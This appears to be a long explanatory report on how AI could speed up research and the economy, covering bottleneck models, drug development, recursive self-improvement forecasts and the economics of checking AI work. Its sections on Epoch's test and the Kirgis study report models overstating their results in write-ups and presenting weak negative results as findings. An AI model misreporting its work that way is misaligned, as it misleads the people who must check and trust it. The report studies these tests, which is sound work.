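The larger numbers in the table also need correcting because they assume that AI makes every telescope and centrifuge infinitely productive. If half of the machine tasks stay as they are, the ceiling when AI automates 90% of human tasks falls from 225 to about 18. A tenfold acceleration then requires AI to automate about 78% of human tasks instead of 53%.

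Amodei guesses that powerful AI would make major discoveries in biology at least ten times as frequent, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He assumes an AI that does nearly everything biologists do, including designing experiments and directing lab robots or people to carry them out. In Jones's terms, this is a very high automation share, which makes Amodei's guess easier to reconcile with Jones's results.

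Amodei's main argument is that perhaps more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system that CRISPR is based on, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that the field was short of ingenuity rather than experiments. The example is a good one, but lists of famous discoveries tend to include ideas that look obvious in hindsight and leave out equally clever ones that failed in the laboratory.

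Amodei treats biology as partly a strong-link process, whereas Jones considers only negative values of θ, the weak-link case. Both can be right, since a single project may need every one of its steps while the field benefits mostly from its best projects. The slowest step still limits how quickly even the best project can finish.

### Why the economy-wide formula gives a smaller gain

At σ = 0.5, which is the same as θ = −1, making one-third of research spending infinitely productive multiplies progress by 2.25. In the formula for the whole economy, the same share and the same σ give only 1.5. The two formulas are

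research: (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ))

economy: (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The exponents here are 2 and 1. They differ because Jones lets the laboratory reallocate its spending, while the economy-wide formula holds the other tasks fixed.

Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million a year on tasks that AI then makes free and $2 million on everything else. If it saves the $1 million and keeps spending $2 million on the other tasks, its progress rises by a factor of 1.5. If it instead moves the $1 million to the other tasks, they receive $3 million, 1.5 times as much as before. Progress then rises by another factor of 1.5, to 2.25 times its original level.

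The two exponents always differ by 1, so moving the money adds another factor of 1/(1 − s). This factor matters most when AI does nearly everything.

Whether a laboratory gets this extra factor depends on what money can buy. Jones assumes that research spending doesn't change wages and prices, because research is only about 3% of the economy. But if every laboratory tried to hire the same few experimentalists at once, their pay would rise and the extra money would buy less. Money also can't shorten a step that takes a fixed time, though it can pay for more projects to run in parallel.

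### How strong the bottlenecks in research are

These numbers depend on θ. If bottlenecks are somewhat weaker (θ = −1/2), infinite productivity on current machine tasks would make progress 3.4 times as fast, and a tenfold acceleration would require AI to take over only about 30% of human tasks. If bottlenecks are stronger (θ = −2), the figures are 1.8 times and 68%.

The best direct evidence comes from *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (2019), by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones. They estimated a research production function separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. θ appeared to be below zero in all of them and was about −1 in the median field.

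The study's weakness, which Jones acknowledges, is that it used differences between people rather than between machines. People on a team differ much less in ability than a person and a computer do at arithmetic. They can also cover for one another, and each does several tasks, so the effect of a weaker colleague may be a poor guide to what happens when one task becomes a million times cheaper. The estimate supports the claim that research has bottlenecks, but its value of −1 can be applied to AI only roughly.

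The evidence from past uses of computers is informal. Jones notes that computers have sped up the calculations in economics enormously without a similar jump in economists' understanding. He also cites the economist Bronwyn Hall on particle physics, where computers transformed important tasks but people still do a large share of the work. One reason is that new tools can create new tasks for people. If AI also creates such tasks, the share of research that is automated will rise more slowly than one would predict from a list of today's tasks.

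Researchers could measure θ more directly by varying how well an AI does each step of a project and recording how the result changes. Most benchmarks don't allow this, because they report only the average share of correct answers. Jones points out that such an average is reasonable for an exam but not for designing a rocket.

### Faster research and faster growth

Jones's multiples describe the speedup at the moment AI improves, before the state of knowledge has changed. That speedup may not last, because each further advance can take more effort as researchers use up the easier ideas. For outcomes such as income per person and the density of computer chips, the evidence he cites suggests that the long-run effect of better AI will be smaller than the initial one.

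Fast progress also has to reach enough fields. Jones calls this a double bottleneck, because slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy. Health is similar. A cure for heart disease would extend many lives, but those patients could still get cancer or dementia, so a very large rise in lifespan requires progress against many diseases.

However, a tenfold acceleration is a very high standard, and a modest acceleration can be transformative if it lasts. Jones gives the example of productivity growth rising from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, which is close to his 1.44 case. After 150 years, people would be about 50 times as rich as today instead of about 15 times, although few people alive now would see most of the difference.

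### Fields that need few experiments and fields that need many

Jones expects superintelligence to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, because thinking makes up nearly all of the work. Suppose AI did everything in a field except experiments, and did it infinitely well. If experiments took up 1% of the original budget, the maximum speedup at θ = −1 would be 10,000-fold. At 10% it would be 100-fold, and at 50% only 4-fold. AI's recent run of proofs fits this pattern, since mathematicians can check a proof without waiting for a biological experiment.

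Particle physics is near the opposite end. Amodei isn't sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better than today's with the same measurements, though he thinks they might get a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Biology is harder to classify. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) contrast data-rich biology with physics, where anomalies that might point to a new theory are sparse. They also find that AI helps more with design than with coming up with questions. But Amodei, who used to work in biology, says its data are often poor even when plentiful. Drug developers may know the shapes of millions of proteins but have few clean measurements of what happens when they block one in a patient.

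AlphaFold has cut the time needed to determine one protein structure from weeks of difficult experiments to minutes, according to Kellogg Insight's *AI's perfection problem* (2026). The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that biologists kept their traditional methods and began to study a wider range of proteins. AlphaFold has not yet made drug development faster, because many of the slow steps in that process still depend on people.

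### Ten years of clinical trials

A new drug must pass three phases of human trials. Phase I mainly tests safety in a small group, Phase II tests whether the drug helps patients, and Phase III confirms the result in a large group. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that clinical development took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. It took slightly longer in 2025 than in 2023, although AI improved rapidly over that period. This is weak evidence about what AI can do, since drugs that finished in 2025 typically entered trials around 2015.

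IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) attributes slow drug development to the time needed to enroll patients, the length of the trials and the gaps between them. In 2025, the IQVIA Institute reported that the gaps totaled 17 months, and a year later it found that they had grown by three months. AI might shorten them by helping companies analyze results and plan the next trial, but eliminating them would only cut development from ten years to a little over eight.

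AI has shortened the work that comes before the trials. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, took 12 to 18 months to go from starting a project to having a candidate for preclinical testing. This usually takes two and a half to four years. The faster work saves patients one to three years, but they still wait about ten more years for the drug.

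In trials so far, drugs developed with AI have succeeded more often than other drugs in Phase I, but not in Phase II. ProMarket describes a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules. They succeeded 80 to 90% of the time in Phase I, compared with a historical rate of about half, and about 40% of the time in Phase II, which is normal for the industry. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) gives a Phase I success rate of 75% for AI-enabled programs at small companies, also well above the rate for similar programs without AI. In Phase II, the two groups succeeded at about the same rate.

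The Phase II rates did not fall, which is encouraging because if AI were merely helping weak drugs pass Phase I, more of them would fail in Phase II. However, both samples are small, and Roland adds that industry-wide success rates did not change. Companies that use AI may also differ from their competitors in other ways, such as the diseases they choose.

The way companies use AI probably explains part of the pattern. Roland found that the largest group of programs used it to design a molecule against a known biological target, while fewer used it to find the target. A better molecule may be safer and easier for the body to absorb, but it won't help patients if blocking its target does nothing for the disease.

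IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) reports that, as of October, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. It lists Insilico's rentosertib, a treatment for a lung disease, as the most advanced of these drugs. According to IntuitionLabs, Insilico registered a Phase III trial of rentosertib in July, estimated to start at the end of August.

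Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib is further along, but people may disagree about how much credit AI deserves. Talent500's *Takeda’s AI-Designed Psoriasis Pill Delivers Strong Late-Stage Results* says that it came from AI-guided discovery. Pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that it completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 14% for a rival pill in the same trial. The FDA expects to decide on it in mid-March 2027. Approval would show that AI can contribute to a successful drug, but a single case wouldn't be enough to show that AI makes success more common.

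### Better predictions and fewer experiments

The main reply to all this is that research could need fewer experiments. Researchers run many of them because they can't predict which ideas will work. An AI that predicted better could save most of that effort, even if cells grew no faster.

Drug development has a lot of room to speed up. ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024) cites a 2021 estimate that only 7.9% of the drugs that enter Phase I are approved, or about one in 13. If AI doubled the success rate in Phase II and nothing else changed, companies would need half as many candidates for each approved drug. If AI could perfectly predict which candidates would succeed, the same number of Phase I trials would produce about 13 times as many approved drugs, although companies would have to pay for many more of the large later trials.

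Jones's formula is compatible with this reply. Suppose experiments take up half of a field's budget and AI does everything else infinitely well, so that progress reaches its ceiling of 4 times its original speed. If better predictions then halve the number of experiments needed for each result, progress doubles to 8 times its original speed. Once experiments are the only bottleneck, progress rises in proportion to how much researchers learn from each one. So intelligence can still have high returns when AI can't run the experiments, as long as it helps choose them.

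*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reviews work that lends this some support. Economists who model research as a search find that AI can reduce the search's cost and length by ranking molecules or materials before anyone tests them. But studies of the pharmaceutical industry find that AI helps most with drugs of medium novelty, and at firms with enough expertise to recognize its false positives. Predictions may be less reliable for the most original drugs because there are fewer similar cases to learn from.

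An AI that removed every unpromising experiment might also prevent some discoveries. Kellogg Insight describes an argument by Julio Ottino and Brian Uzzi, two professors of management, that science benefits from redundant efforts and failed attempts because these sometimes lead to discoveries nobody was looking for. This is a reason to keep some speculative experiments, but it hardly justifies giving patients drugs that a good model could have ruled out.

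A more effective drug might need shorter trials, but better predictions don't shorten the trials of a drug that works. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a benefit. The cancer drug daraxonrasib more than doubled median survival in a Phase III trial, according to Drug Discovery News' *FDA approves first RAS-targeting drug for pancreatic cancer*. BioCentury's *Six first-in-class approvals in August* (2026) reports that the FDA approved it in August 2026, only 40 days after its maker applied.

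Regulators can also speed up the process. Prime Therapeutics' *Trending Topics & Drug Approvals* (2026) describes two trials that send their results to the FDA in real time and a larger pilot that is planned. But faster reporting and review save time mainly after patients have produced the data. Daraxonrasib's Phase III trial still had to enroll 500 patients and follow them long enough to measure how much longer they lived.

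## AI that improves AI

AI research avoids some of the slowest steps in drug development, such as enrolling patients, because most of its experiments run on computers. A better AI can also help build its successor, which a better cancer drug can't do. If AI is good at AI research, it could help fix its own weaknesses, and what it does badly today would be a poor guide to its eventual impact.

Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan (2026) argued that the "normal technology" view, which expects AI to change society slowly, holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks that pattern. He takes that possibility seriously but thinks no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

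The loop can have bottlenecks of its own. Someone has to choose a question, write code, run experiments and interpret the results, and a weakness at one of these steps could hold up the rest.

### Two kinds of progress

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. As in the growth models, the tasks are complementary, and AI can do some of them while people have to do the others. AI can improve in two ways:

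- **Capability** is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- **Efficiency** is how much research a unit of computing power produces on those tasks.

Tadepalli treats quality and low cost as interchangeable within a task, so doing a task better counts as a gain in efficiency. Efficiency therefore rises as AI improves at what it can already do, while capability rises as its weaknesses disappear.

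Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and its computers can run enough AI to do the work of another 1,000. If the AI can do 90% of the tasks, the company has the equivalent of 2,000 researchers. Raising that share to 99% adds nothing, because the same computing power is spread over more tasks.

Now suppose the AI can do only half the tasks, but the computers can supply the work of a million researchers. With σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's main value, the company produces as much as about 5,800 researchers would. Making the AI ten times as efficient raises this only to about 5,900, because the same 1,000 people still have to do the other half of the tasks.

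Research output is therefore subject to two limits:

output ≤ L + X

output ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is the number of human researchers, X is the amount of AI labor measured in researchers, and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The second limit is the same ceiling as in Benjamin Jones's model of research. Efficiency raises the first limit and capability raises the second. In the long run, output can grow only as fast as the slower-growing limit.

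Both limits have to rise quickly because ideas get harder to find. AI companies have needed more and more researchers to keep up their pace, so if they stopped hiring, AI would have to supply the missing growth. Tadepalli turns this into two ratios:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research staff

capability returns = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / [(1 − σ) × growth of research staff]

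Progress keeps accelerating only if both ratios are above 1. If either is below 1, progress eventually slows, however high the other is.

### Close to the threshold

Tadepalli estimates that research staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, while AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year at a fixed task. These correspond to continuous growth rates of 0.86 and 0.92, and dividing the second by the first gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

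Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of the tasks in AI research. Epoch AI has made a first attempt, listing more than sixty tasks and rating how far current AI automates each on a scale from 0 to 5. Tadepalli instead uses the time horizon, a measure from the nonprofit evaluator METR. It is the length of task that an AI completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

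The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software rather than more computing power. Each doubling is estimated to let AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This gives capability returns of 3.45, well above the threshold.

| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
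| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

The last column comes from 200,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn at random from ranges that cover the published evidence. Both ratios were above 1 in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too poor and too old to support such an estimate.

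The more robust result is that efficiency was the lower ratio in 80% of the simulations. In this model, then, acceleration is probably limited by how quickly AI becomes better and cheaper at research tasks it can already do, rather than by its weak spots. The elasticity σ strongly affects forecasts of economic growth, but knowing its exact value would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, compared with 45% for the rate of efficiency growth.

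Estimates of that rate differ more than tenfold. One study, which measured how fast the price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell, implies a growth rate of 1.17 a year. Another, which counted only improvements that help equally at every scale of computing, gives 0.09. If the second estimate were right, efficiency returns would be about 0.1 and the loop would fade out quickly.

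The estimate for capability also depends on Tadepalli's questionable assumption that an AI can do every task up to a certain length and none longer. This assumption rules out jaggedness by definition. A judgment that takes an expert ten minutes may be harder for AI than a week of programming. If so, a longer time horizon wouldn't remove that weakness, and capability could be the limit after all.

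The evidence on long tasks is thin too. Tadepalli's main estimate of how much research work consists of long tasks rests on 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, none longer than 18.5 hours. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### Computing power for training and experiments

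The largest omission is the computing power a company needs to train new models and test ideas, beyond what it uses to run AI researchers. If a million AI researchers each had a promising idea, most would have to wait for chips to test it.

This is less serious if more thinking can replace experiments. Tadepalli cites two estimates by Whitfill and Wu of the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labor. When they counted all research computing, the elasticity was 2.58, so labor could easily replace computing power. When they counted only experiments at the scale of the largest models, it was about zero. In that case, a shortage of chips could stop the acceleration even if both of Tadepalli's conditions held.

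Two other omissions could make an explosion more likely than the simulations suggest. Tadepalli's model always leaves some tasks to people, so it can't represent fully automated research. It also counts an AI that chooses research directions far better than any person as only more efficient at that one task, although other forecasters expect such judgment to drive much of the acceleration.

### What agents do at OpenAI

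OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the share rose from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

These are shares of the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they don't mean that AI does 46% of the research. The trend is also hard to interpret. Success rates could rise because researchers learned what to delegate, or understate AI's improvement because researchers began to delegate harder work. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that a person had still stepped in on more than half of the longer tasks that succeeded.

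Success rates varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for running models and serving them to users. The low success rate on serving code is a problem for the self-improvement loop, because this code is one of the places where engineers make models more efficient, and efficiency is the likely limit in Tadepalli's model.

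But a low success rate may do little harm there, because engineers can test many versions of the code and keep the best. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly argues that companies have used agents productively to improve efficiency because success is easy to check. Narayanan and his co-authors still don't expect such gains to produce explosive progress.

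OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI labor a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some used as much as $23,000. These costs limit how many AI researchers a company can run, which is another reason to take the efficiency condition seriously.

### AI that chooses experiments better than experts

If chips for experiments are scarce, an AI that needs fewer experiments is as useful as more chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this ability with eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist attacks. The AI under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate, fixed AI wrote the code and ran the experiments. Each attempt had 40 hours on one high-end chip.

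Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best expert attempt on each problem served as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline, meaning it typically needed less than half as much computing time to reach the same score. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead is probably real but its size is uncertain. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

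Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency on these problems has doubled about every three months, so they reach good results much sooner. Their final scores, regardless of computing time, have shown no such acceleration and have doubled every 14.6 months.

Part of the skill is predicting how an experiment will turn out without running it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models' errors were about halfway between the error from assuming the score would be the same as last time and the smallest error that random variation allows. Better predictions would ease the bottleneck that Tadepalli leaves out.

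These problems, however, are easier to work on than much of frontier research. Each has a clear score that a researcher can check within minutes, while real research rarely comes with a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54. The experts had seen the scoring method, so the second comparison put the model at a disadvantage, and with only four problems the fall could be due to chance.

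### AI that fails to invent a method

Epoch AI tested whether models could find a technique that worked as well as one humans recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It chose models that had never seen the human method. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models overstated these results in their write-ups.

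The comparison favors people, because Owen and Bye already knew that the human method worked. Many other researchers had presumably spent months on ideas that came to nothing, and the test doesn't count those failures against people. A few failed attempts by AI show that a company can't yet give a model this kind of problem and expect an answer, but they don't show what thousands of attempts would find.

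Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents even more freedom. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each paper, plus computing time for experiments. The papers' original authors reviewed the results as they would a conference submission and scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

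The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers. But the agents dismissed these directions after testing them on small or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers pointed out problems, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

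Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. The software around the model could also have caused the failures, but a second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways. The researchers disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had committed to an approach too early.

### Why both results can be true

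Opus 4.8, whose papers the experts rejected, was 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts on TasteVal, a difference well within the margin of error. So a model can be about as good as an expert at choosing experiments and still produce research that experts consider poor.

The main reason is that TasteVal doesn't require invention. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI's final solutions by how new they were. Most of the better ones combined or adapted known methods, and none contained a major component new to the literature. They also checked about 1,600 more experiments from the best attempts, including ones that failed, and found no inventions.

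But the experts didn't invent anything in the test. Of their solutions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified a known method. A model can beat them by searching through known methods more efficiently. To match the human invention in Epoch's test, a model would have had to find a method it couldn't have learned from its training data.

TasteVal also gives the AI its research question. In ordinary research, someone has to decide which questions are worth asking and when an answer is good enough. Anthropic tested part of this judgment by asking models to choose between two research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experienced safety researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time, so experts often disagree too.

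In all three tests of research, the models were poor judges of how strong their evidence was. In TasteVal, the strongest experts measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. The models in Epoch's test overstated their results, and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues presented weak negative results as real findings. People therefore still have to check the work, which limits how much of it a company can run in parallel.

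How much this slows AI progress depends on where progress comes from. If it comes mostly from many small improvements that a test can confirm, AI's strengths may be enough for it to keep improving AI. If it depends on occasional inventions, people may have to supply them for now. They could still do so faster than before because AI would test each idea, but the time they need to come up with ideas would limit progress. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that their trend could slow if further gains require new ideas.

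### Forecasts of automated AI research

Jaffe and Sherburn also applied their trend to a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. This moved the model's median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028, and raised from 51% to 88% the probability that better research judgment alone would set off runaway progress. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, since it assumes that judgment improves as quickly in large-scale research as it does on problems that fit on one chip.

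A month later, the AI Futures Project shortened its own forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

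Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. This is more direct evidence than a benchmark, because it covers real work with all its bottlenecks. But a speedup can come from automating the easier tasks and then level off. In Tadepalli's model, research can go faster for a while even when one of the two ratios is below 1.

Ege Erdil, a researcher long skeptical of a sudden takeoff, gave a later forecast in a November debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. The debate's host, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, had moved to a much earlier forecast two weeks before.

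Erdil's earlier work helps explain the longer forecast. In interviews, Erdil has argued that researchers need both ideas and computing power for experiments, so adding millions of AI researchers without more chips would achieve much less than one would expect from their number. With two colleagues, Erdil estimated the returns to software research in computer chess at 0.83, below the threshold of 1 for self-sustaining acceleration. The interval around that estimate, 0.53 to 1.12, includes the threshold, and chess programs may be a poor guide to language models. Tadepalli's own estimate of efficiency returns is 1.07, and a fall of about 6% would bring it down to the threshold.

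## How firms work around what AI does badly, and what it does to wages

Better AI may eventually remove today's weaknesses, but firms have to work with the systems they can buy now. They can give the tasks that AI does badly to people, rearrange the work so that those tasks matter less, or check all of the AI's output and fix the mistakes. These choices affect how much an AI with uneven abilities is worth to a firm. They also affect wages, because firms often still pay people to do the tasks that AI does badly.

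### A business case that GPT-4 got wrong

The consultant experiment behind the phrase "jagged frontier" shows what can go wrong when people don't know where an AI is weak. According to Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

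Some of the consultants invented a product and planned its launch, a job with 18 subtasks that suited GPT-4. With AI, they completed 12.2% more subtasks and worked 25.1% faster, and their work was about 40% better in quality.

Other consultants analyzed a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The right answer required combining figures from a spreadsheet with information from interviews. Without AI, 84.5% got it right. In the two groups with AI, 60.0% and 70.6% did, an average of 19 percentage points lower.

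Most consultants could solve this case without AI, so many of those who had it would probably have done better to ignore it. Some of the wrong answers looked credible, according to MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* Kate Kellogg, one of the researchers, recommended that firms give employees time to learn where AI works well, with feedback on their performance.

The experiment can't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary work, because the researchers chose the task for its difficulty. GPT-4 is also an old model now, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. But a newer model can do the same damage when it gives a wrong answer that sounds right and the user can't tell it's wrong.

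### Why an average score can mislead a firm

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Joshua Gans treats this as a problem of information. He compares an AI's knowledge to a bridge whose pillars are the questions it can answer. Between pillars, the AI has to guess from the nearest answers it has, so it is least reliable in the middle of a long gap.

Suppose the gaps alternate between 2 and 8 meters. Their average length is 5 meters, but someone who crosses the bridge spends only 20% of the walk on short gaps and 80% on long ones. The average gap as that person experiences it is

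0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters

A person who can accept gaps of up to 6 meters is right to stay off the bridge, even though the ordinary average makes it look safe. Gans's full model spaces the pillars at random, and the experienced gap is on average twice the ordinary average.

A better AI has more pillars. Doubling the number of pillars cuts the gaps to 1 and 4 meters and the average gap the user experiences to 3.4 meters, which this user would accept. But the user still spends 80% of the walk on the longer gaps. So an AI can become much more reliable while its failures remain just as unevenly distributed and just as surprising.

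A user who knows which tasks an AI does reliably doesn't need to wait for a better one. They can use it for those tasks and handle the rest another way, so an AI that is too risky to use blindly can still be worth having. This knowledge is most valuable while the AI is too unreliable for blind use, and less valuable once it can be trusted everywhere. Gans also shows that users learn the AI's weak spots slowly when there are many different kinds of tasks.

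The bridge example assumes that a user's tasks are spread evenly along the bridge. A revised version of *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) instead uses each organization's own mix of tasks. An AI does worse at a firm than on a public benchmark exactly when the firm mostly needs the tasks that the AI handles worst.

For example, suppose an AI gets 95% of routine questions right and 60% of unusual ones. On a benchmark with 90% routine questions, it scores 91.5%. At a firm where 70% of the questions are unusual, it would be right only 70.5% of the time. At a firm with only routine questions, it would be right 95% of the time, so the benchmark can also understate an AI's accuracy in use.

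Gans recommends that AI companies publish scores for each category of task, so that firms can weight them by their own needs. This would take the companies little effort. The scores would help only if AI performs about equally well on tasks within a category, but a benchmark might well have put both of the consultants' tasks under "business analysis".

### What it costs to check the work

A firm that can't predict where an AI will fail has to check its output. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the time this takes. A person briefs the AI, checks the result and tries again until it is good. If each round takes t hours of the person's time and the AI succeeds with probability q, the expected total is t/q hours.

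Suppose a report takes eight hours to write by hand, and briefing the AI and checking its draft takes two. If half the drafts are good, getting a good one takes two tries on average, or four hours, so the AI saves half the work. If only a quarter are good, it takes four tries, or eight hours, and the AI saves nothing. An AI that succeeds 25% of the time is useful only when each round of briefing and checking takes less than a quarter as long as doing the work by hand.

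Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the cost of checking AI's work to become the main limit on what AI adds to the economy. In their theory, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep making automation cheaper, while the cost of checking depends on human time and falls much more slowly. They think this explains why chat, images and short pieces of code were the first AI products to spread widely, since a person can check each in seconds.

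They also think the supply of good checkers could shrink. People learn to judge work by doing the routine parts of it first, so a firm that automates its entry-level jobs may have fewer experts later. A firm may also use AI's work unchecked when checking costs more than it is worth to the firm, particularly if other people would bear most of the harm.

This argument is plausible but theoretical, and Catalini and colleagues don't establish how fast checking costs are changing in practice. These costs have fallen sharply in mathematics, where computers can check proofs. But most office work has no such test, and a second AI may miss the same mistakes as the first.

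The cases that AI leaves to people may also be the ones that take the most work. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) makes this point about automated reviews inside organizations, where a high success rate on routine cases doesn't show how much labor the exceptions need. In a hypothetical office, 80 routine cases take 50 hours and 20 difficult ones take another 50. If AI handles all the routine cases, it automates 80% of the cases but only 50% of the labor. If a person then spends 15 minutes checking each routine case, that adds 20 hours and reduces the total saving to 30%.

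### Why a firm may give AI a step it does badly

A firm can reduce checking by letting the AI do several steps in a row and having a person check only the final result. Demirer and colleagues call this a chain. The AI has to get every step right, so a chain fails more often than any of its steps would alone.

In their main example, a piece of work has three steps. AI time is free, and the numbers are units of a person's time.

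| Step | Time by hand | Time to brief and check AI | AI's success rate | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm assigns each step separately, it should give steps 1 and 2 to a person and step 3 to the AI, for a total cost of 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 units. If the AI does all three steps and a person checks only the last, the chain succeeds about 26% of the time (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) and costs 4/0.2565 = 15.6 units. That is less than half the cost, even though the AI gets step 2 wrong 70% of the time.

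Step 2 goes to the AI because of its position in the chain. If a person did it, somebody would have to do or check step 1 separately, which takes 25 units. Letting the AI repeat the whole chain when it fails at step 2 takes fewer units.

The example depends on the final check catching every earlier mistake, which is often unrealistic. Checking step 1 alone takes most of 25 units, so a 4-unit check of step 3 seems unlikely to find step 1's errors. If step 1 is collecting data and step 3 is writing a report, a well-written report could rest on the wrong data. Checking all three steps each time would take 32.5 units per attempt and about 127 in total, far more than doing everything by hand. Chains make sense when a bad step visibly spoils the result, as when a program doesn't run.

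The order of the steps in a job also matters. Demirer and colleagues consider a job with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds of step alternate, using AI isn't worthwhile, and people do all four steps at a cost of 28 units. If the two steps AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI does both and the cost falls to 24.2. Two jobs with the same share of tasks that AI can do can therefore benefit from it very differently.

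The benefits of AI progress may also come in jumps. In another example, a task has a hard step and an easy step, one after the other, and the AI slowly becomes more reliable at both. The firm doesn't use the AI until the AI gets the easy step right half the time. It then uses the AI only for the easy step, until the success rate on that step reaches about 92%. At that point it gives the AI both steps, although the AI still fails at the hard one in three out of five attempts. A firm can therefore automate a task while the AI is still weak at part of it, as long as failures are cheap to detect and the work is cheap to redo.

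#### Evidence from how people use Claude

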